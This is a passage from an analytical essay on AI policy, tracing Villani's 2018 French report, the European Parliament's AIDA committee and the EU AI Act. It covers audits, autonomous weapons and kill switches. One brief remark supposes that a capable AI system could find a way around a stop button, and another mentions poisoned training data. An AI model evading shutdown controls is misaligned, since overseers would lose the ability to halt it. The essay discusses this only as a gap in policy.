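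- An independent international jury would choose them, and their funding would last at least seven years.
- Researchers would receive higher pay, face less paperwork and teach one or two courses a year.
- Companies would pay to join, with smaller firms paying less, and could agree a joint project within about a week.
- All the institutes would share a supercomputer built for AI.

The government acted on the plan quickly. It held a competition in 2018 and chose four institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, which was the lowest number Villani had suggested. The supercomputer, Jean Zay, went into service near Paris in 2019. In 2024 the state expanded the scheme to nine "AI clusters", including successors to the original four.

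Villani considered low pay a main cause of the brain drain and called for researchers' starting salaries to be at least doubled, which would have brought them to about 3.4 times the minimum wage. From 2021, the government guaranteed new researchers only twice the minimum wage. The state had found it easier to set up institutes than to change the pay scales of the whole public research system.

The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reviewed the wider strategy in November 2025. It recognised successes in research and innovation but thought France had done too little to spread AI among ordinary businesses and in public administration. The use of AI in government had been one of Villani's priorities. He had wanted the state to lead by example, with a coordinator across ministries and a central team of about thirty specialists.

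### Strong AI and the singularity

Villani did not discuss strong AI or superintelligence in the report. He mentioned the singularity, the idea that machines will one day improve themselves beyond human control, only as a "myth" that fed public fears and that prominent people in the industry had promoted. He called existential threats "speculative" and turned to the algorithms that already influence what people read, what they buy and whether they get a loan. Impatience with such speculation was common at the time. In a commentary on the report, the French technology blog Opinions Libres also wrote that people misunderstood AI and associated it with science-fiction myths.

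*What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a Villani mission leaflet published with the report, is more explicit, calling strong AI "highly unlikely anytime soon". It says that anyone who doubts this need only talk briefly to the most advanced chatbot. That was a fair test in 2018, but repeating it in late 2026 gives a very different impression. The leaflet also points out that earlier technologies raised similar fears, but this is a weak argument because false alarms about other machines are little evidence of what a strong AI would do.

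Villani therefore reached no conclusion on loss of control. The report's section called "How Do We Stay in Control?" deals with the police, the courts and the armed forces.

### Audits, tests and an ethics committee

A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. In older software, a programmer wrote the rules, such as refusing a loan below a certain income, and could look up which rule led to a decision. A deep neural network may use millions of numbers adjusted during training, so nobody can trace its decisions in the same way. Villani considered it unacceptable for society to allow important decisions to be made without explanation. He asked for public funding of research on more explainable models, better interfaces and what people need from an explanation. Unlike the House of Lords committee, he did not say that opaque systems should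 stay out of use in the meantime.

His proposal for audits was more practical, because an auditor does not always need to understand the code. To check a recruitment website for discrimination, an auditor could submit large numbers of invented CVs from men and women with the same careers and compare the interviews and salaries offered. Certified public experts would run these tests for courts and regulators, and could require a company to open an interface for them. Journalists and associations would receive support to run their own. Developers would also have to assess the risk of discrimination themselves, much as European law already required for privacy.

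These audits would mostly reveal unfairness. For product safety, Villani wanted the LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, to develop test methods for AI and become the competent authority for evaluating it. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, would monitor threats such as manipulated training data or an altered stop sign that a driverless car misreads. He insisted that developers consider safety from the start. This is hard to reconcile with his sandboxes, for which an application would count as approved if the authorities had not replied within three months. That deadline suits a harmless app much better than a medical device or a drone.

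He also proposed a national ethics committee for digital technology and AI, modelled on the one France had founded for medicine and the life sciences in 1983. It would advise the government, hold public debates and be able to choose its own subjects. The government set up a pilot committee in 2019 and made it permanent in 2024.

### Policing and weapons

Police forces can use predictive software to find places where crime is likely or to identify likely offenders and victims. Villani cited an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that estimated prisoners' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that the program overestimated the risk far more often for black prisoners than for white ones.

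Villani also warned that a judge who releases a prisoner against the software's advice has to defend that decision, while a judge who follows the advice does not. The same goes for a police officer who ignores a recommended patrol route. French law had prohibited court decisions based solely on automated profiling since 1978, but a judge who always agrees with the software still complies with that rule. Villani wanted a fixed procedure to ensure that a human being could always be held responsible. He also asked whether machines should be barred from some decisions altogether but did not name any, whereas the German commission ruled out learning systems for officials' discretionary decisions.

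*Villani's Report* (2018), an analysis by the French think tank IRIS, pointed out that defence had an important place in Villani's own report. Villani accepted that people must remain responsible for the use of lethal force, but did not call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought France could lead the international talks on rules without giving up advanced capabilities or falling behind other states.

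Villani proposed a scale of autonomy for weapons instead of a single definition. Like the scale for driverless cars, it would run from 0 to 5. Missile defence systems, torpedoes and remotely operated weapons would not count as lethal autonomous weapons. The public, he wrote, was worried about the top level, where a machine adapts to any situation as a person would, and many experts thought this was a long way off. The scale could make the debate calmer, but rules that applied only to the top level would not cover a simple drone that picks its own targets in a limited area. The British defence ministry's definition had the same weakness.

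Villani also suggested that France study both ways to make a weapon abandon its mission or destroy itself and the use of regular reviews for systems that keep learning after deployment. Because the necessary components came from civilian companies, anyone with a grounding in AI might turn them into a weapon. He therefore proposed an observatory to monitor the spread of autonomous weapons, similar to those for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

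### French policy on risk since 2024

The government appointed a new AI Commission in September 2023, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who had led telecoms and technology organisations. Its March 2024 report came out after ChatGPT's release, but its priorities were similar to Villani's: computing power, data, talent and national independence. The commission warned against too much pessimism or optimism, and did not expect mass unemployment. It asked for about €5 billion a year in public money for five years, many times the yearly amount in Macron's 2018 plan.

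In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The organisers gave more room to investment, jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest than these subjects had received at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The closing declaration called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and Villani's 2018 report had a chapter on each of these aims. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, and the British government complained that it dealt too little with national security.

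Shortly before the summit, France founded INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA is a network of existing bodies, including the LNE and ANSSI, which Villani had wanted to put in charge of testing and security. Its work also covers the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models, which Villani had not asked anyone to test.

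## The European Parliament's special committee, 2020 to 2022

The European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) started work in September 2020, as the German inquiry was ending. According to the news site ActuIA, its first task was to analyse the effect of AI on the EU economy and its sectors. It was also to study other countries' strategies and draw up a plan for the EU.

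AIDA consisted of 33 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Outside experts spoke at its hearings but, unlike those on the German commission, had no say over the text of the report. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired the committee. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and negotiates changes with the other political groups. The committee's inquiries lasted 18 months, according to a press release republished by IEU Monitoring (2022). Its mandate ended on 23 March 2022, the day after it adopted its report, according to minutes from the European Parliament (2022).

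### A report without legal force

AIDA produced an own-initiative report, which Parliament can adopt without waiting for the European Commission to propose a law. The report becomes a resolution if a majority of MEPs voting in plenary supports it. Parliament can use a resolution to press the Commission or national governments to act, but it doesn't oblige them to do so and creates no duties for anyone who builds or uses AI.

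The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, seven months after AIDA had started. Parliament's standing committees prepare its amendments to proposed laws. Several of them wanted charge of the AI Act, and the internal market and civil liberties committees did not receive joint charge of it until December 2021. AIDA was temporary and had no legislative powers, so it could comment on the proposal but not amend it.

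Voss wrote in the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) that Parliament needed an ad hoc digital committee with legislative powers. The other members dropped this demand and only asked the EU institutions to get better at settling disputes over competence, which can delay laws.

### Behind the United States and China

AIDA's main conclusion was that the EU had fallen behind in AI and might have to follow standards set by others, often undemocratic governments. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) notes that only 7 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2020. Investors put €25 billion into AI and blockchain companies each year, of which the United States and China received more than 80 per cent and the EU 7 per cent. European researchers, however, produced 26 per cent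 of high-value research publications on AI.

The members saw regulation as the one area where the EU was ahead. They hoped that the world's first general AI law would let the EU and other democracies set standards elsewhere. They worried about China, which had signed standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries. But being first does not guarantee such influence. Foreign companies follow European rules if they need European customers, which depends more on the size of the market than on the date of the law.

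The EU Roadmap for AI, a plan for the period to 2030, covers subjects ranging from fibre-optic cables to school curricula. The members wanted new digital laws to be regulations, which apply directly in every member state, because 27 national versions would hold back small companies. They asked for more research money, better pay for researchers and easier access to data. They also supported the Commission's goal of 20 million information technology specialists, up from 7.8 million in 2019. The EU could not legislate on some of these matters, so the members recommended further talks with national governments.

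AIDA's members wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use, with strict safeguards for high-risk uses and often only transparency duties for low-risk ones. A use's risk class would depend on its context and on how likely, severe and irreversible the harm could be. The German commission had been divided over risk classes. AIDA's members accepted them, but the European Commission had already built its proposal around them.

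Accounts of what AIDA said about the public debate differ. According to a press release republished by IEU Monitoring (2022), the adopted text says that the debate should focus on AI's enormous potential. That is closer to Voss's draft than to the final version. The draft said that the benefits should guide regulation and public communication. In the final version, the members encouraged a debate on how to use AI's potential in line with European values, and said that both benefits and risks should guide regulation. Pingen (2022) emphasized the risks in her headline, *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI*.

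### From Voss's draft to the final text

The draft came out in November 2021. Voss had more recommendations than the length limit allowed, so he put a longer version on his website and said he would submit the missing paragraphs as amendments. MEPs tabled more than 1,100 amendments. One batch, the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), is 169 pages long.

Much of the dispute was about tone. Voss had called the global technology race a "fight for survival" and warned that the EU would become a "digital colony" of China, the United States and other states. He had described AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. Progressive groups thought the draft was too focused on international competition, Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). MEPs from the left and centre also insisted on removing Voss's calls to reform the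 EU's privacy law. The colony metaphor, which Villani had also used, disappeared from the text, but Voss repeated it in the plenary debate, according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

The members removed the reference to machines escaping human control from the passage on AGI. Voss had written that many fears rested on hypothetical ideas such as general AI and superintelligence, which could in theory "create machines that could even break free from human control". He added that there were significant doubts whether such AI was possible at all. In the final version, the only theoretical danger is that machine intelligence might outperform human intelligence in many areas. The members also deleted an earlier remark by Voss that nobody needed to rewrite the law to stop intelligent machines from taking over.

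They replaced these remarks with a statement that lawmakers had to deal with the current risks of automated decisions, because AI used without safeguards had already led to racial and sex discrimination. This was better than Voss's next paragraph, where he had called the vast majority of systems almost or completely risk-free. But Voss had at least mentioned loss of control, if only to play it down, and the redrafted passage did not.

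The members rewrote more thoroughly the passages on biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces, voices or other physical traits. Voss had called using AI to collect such data potentially "highly appropriate and beneficial", with examples ranging from finding victims of human trafficking to punishing illegal parking. He wanted the police to use real-time facial recognition in select locations, and suggested that carefully developed algorithms might be more neutral than human officers.

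The final version has neither the examples nor the request for facial recognition. The members wrote that collecting biometric data could be either intrusive and damaging or beneficial, and warned of mass surveillance. They still wanted the police to have AI tools, but asked for meaningful human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. They also condemned European companies for selling authoritarian regimes biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU. They did not ask for a ban on real-time facial recognition, which left that question to the negotiators of the AI Act.

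### Two votes and the opposition

The committee adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Both votes against came from The Left. The six who abstained belonged to two groups on the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Identity and Democracy.

The plenary then adopted the report on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, 26 of the 34 votes against came from The Left, and none of its members voted in favour. Almost all ECR members abstained, while Identity and Democracy split between abstaining and voting in favour.

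The voting records do not include reasons. The Left may have disliked the passages on defence, where the committee highlighted the importance of the European Defence Fund for military AI research, or the emphasis on global competition that remained after the redrafting. Unlike the Bundestag's commission, AIDA did not print dissenting opinions beside the disputed passages, so the objections are much harder to trace.

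### Safety in the final text

AIDA set AGI aside, as the other three inquiries had done. Its report said that AI could still only solve clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition. By May 2022 this was a poor description of the best systems. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020 by the American company OpenAI, could translate, summarise and write simple computer code without separate training for each task.

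The AIDA committee reached no conclusion on loss of control. It came closest in warning that AI in military command centres or missile launch facilities could escalate an automated conflict if people used it improperly and without oversight. It also noted that people may come to trust a system more than their own judgement and lose the skills they need to correct it.

The members' main technical safeguard was a "stop button", which Voss had called a "kill switch", that would let a person halt a high-risk system at any moment. Such a button is useful when a machine malfunctions in front of an operator, but less useful if nobody notices the problem in time or if a capable system finds a way around the button. The members did not discuss either case. They also wanted humans to be able to understand a system's reasoning at all times, although three paragraphs earlier they had accepted that explanations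 might not always be possible.

Voss had considered it enough for developers to assess their own high-risk systems before release, with market surveillance and enforcement afterwards, but the committee's members added independent third-party assessments. They also suggested an EU-wide certification scheme for trustworthy AI, drawing on existing German and Maltese schemes, and trials for medical AI similar to those for new drugs. Developers of high-risk systems would keep secure logs so that investigators could find out what had gone wrong. These proposals were at least as demanding as the German commission's request for certification and approval procedures, but again they dealt with products with a known use.

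The committee listed disinformation, deepfakes, identity theft, AI-powered malware and the manipulation of training data as forms of misuse. It wanted stronger cybersecurity and rewards for people who find vulnerabilities. It did not discuss whether AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Voss's draft did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, though he had expressed concern about Russian and Chinese research and warned that armed groups could soon turn cheap drones into weapons that needed no human oversight. The final version calls for international negotiations on a binding treaty that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and require a human to remain responsible for selecting a target and for taking lethal action. Parliament and the German commission had already made similar demands.

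### From AIDA to the AI Act

AIDA's clearest influence on the AI Act came through its members. Tudorache was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act while he chaired AIDA, and the other, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, sat on the committee too. Eva Maydell, also a member, wrote the industry committee's opinion on the Act. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri worked on that opinion for the Social Democrats, and Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 113 amendments under her name. These MEPs had heard experts on AI for up to 18 months before the hardest negotiations began.

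It is much harder to trace particular rules to AIDA. Parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi that nobody should exaggerate the link between the two texts, and Voss's colleagues accused him of trying to connect them. Both texts include the risk-based approach and regulatory sandboxes, but the Commission had proposed them first. On liability, AIDA wanted operators of high-risk systems to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The Commission proposed a more modest liability law in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

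The rules on general-purpose models have a different origin. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a program that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk but a spam filter would not. This doesn't work well for a model that can do both and much else, because its developer may not know what customers will use it for.

National governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. They had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021, and their common position of 6 December 2022 already included rules for it. ChatGPT made the subject far more urgent, and in June 2023 Parliament voted for specific duties for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Negotiators reached a compromise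 in December 2023.

Under the compromise, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Their providers must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

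A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can meet these duties and lists loss of control among the risks they should examine. None of this can come from AIDA's conclusions, because the committee's members had described AI as a set of tools for narrow tasks. Tudorache and Benifei helped to negotiate the duties, but they were responding to systems that AIDA had hardly considered.

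Parliament went further than AIDA on facial recognition in 2023 and voted to ban its real-time use in public places. The final law bans it for the police in principle but allows exceptions, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

The duties in the AI Act take effect in stages. The first bans, including one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The duties for new general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

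The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "omnibus" package. Parliament and the national governments agreed in May 2026 to move the start to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. They also agreed to ban systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The rules for high-risk uses that AIDA had supported will now take effect more than two years after the rules for general-purpose models, which AIDA had not asked for.
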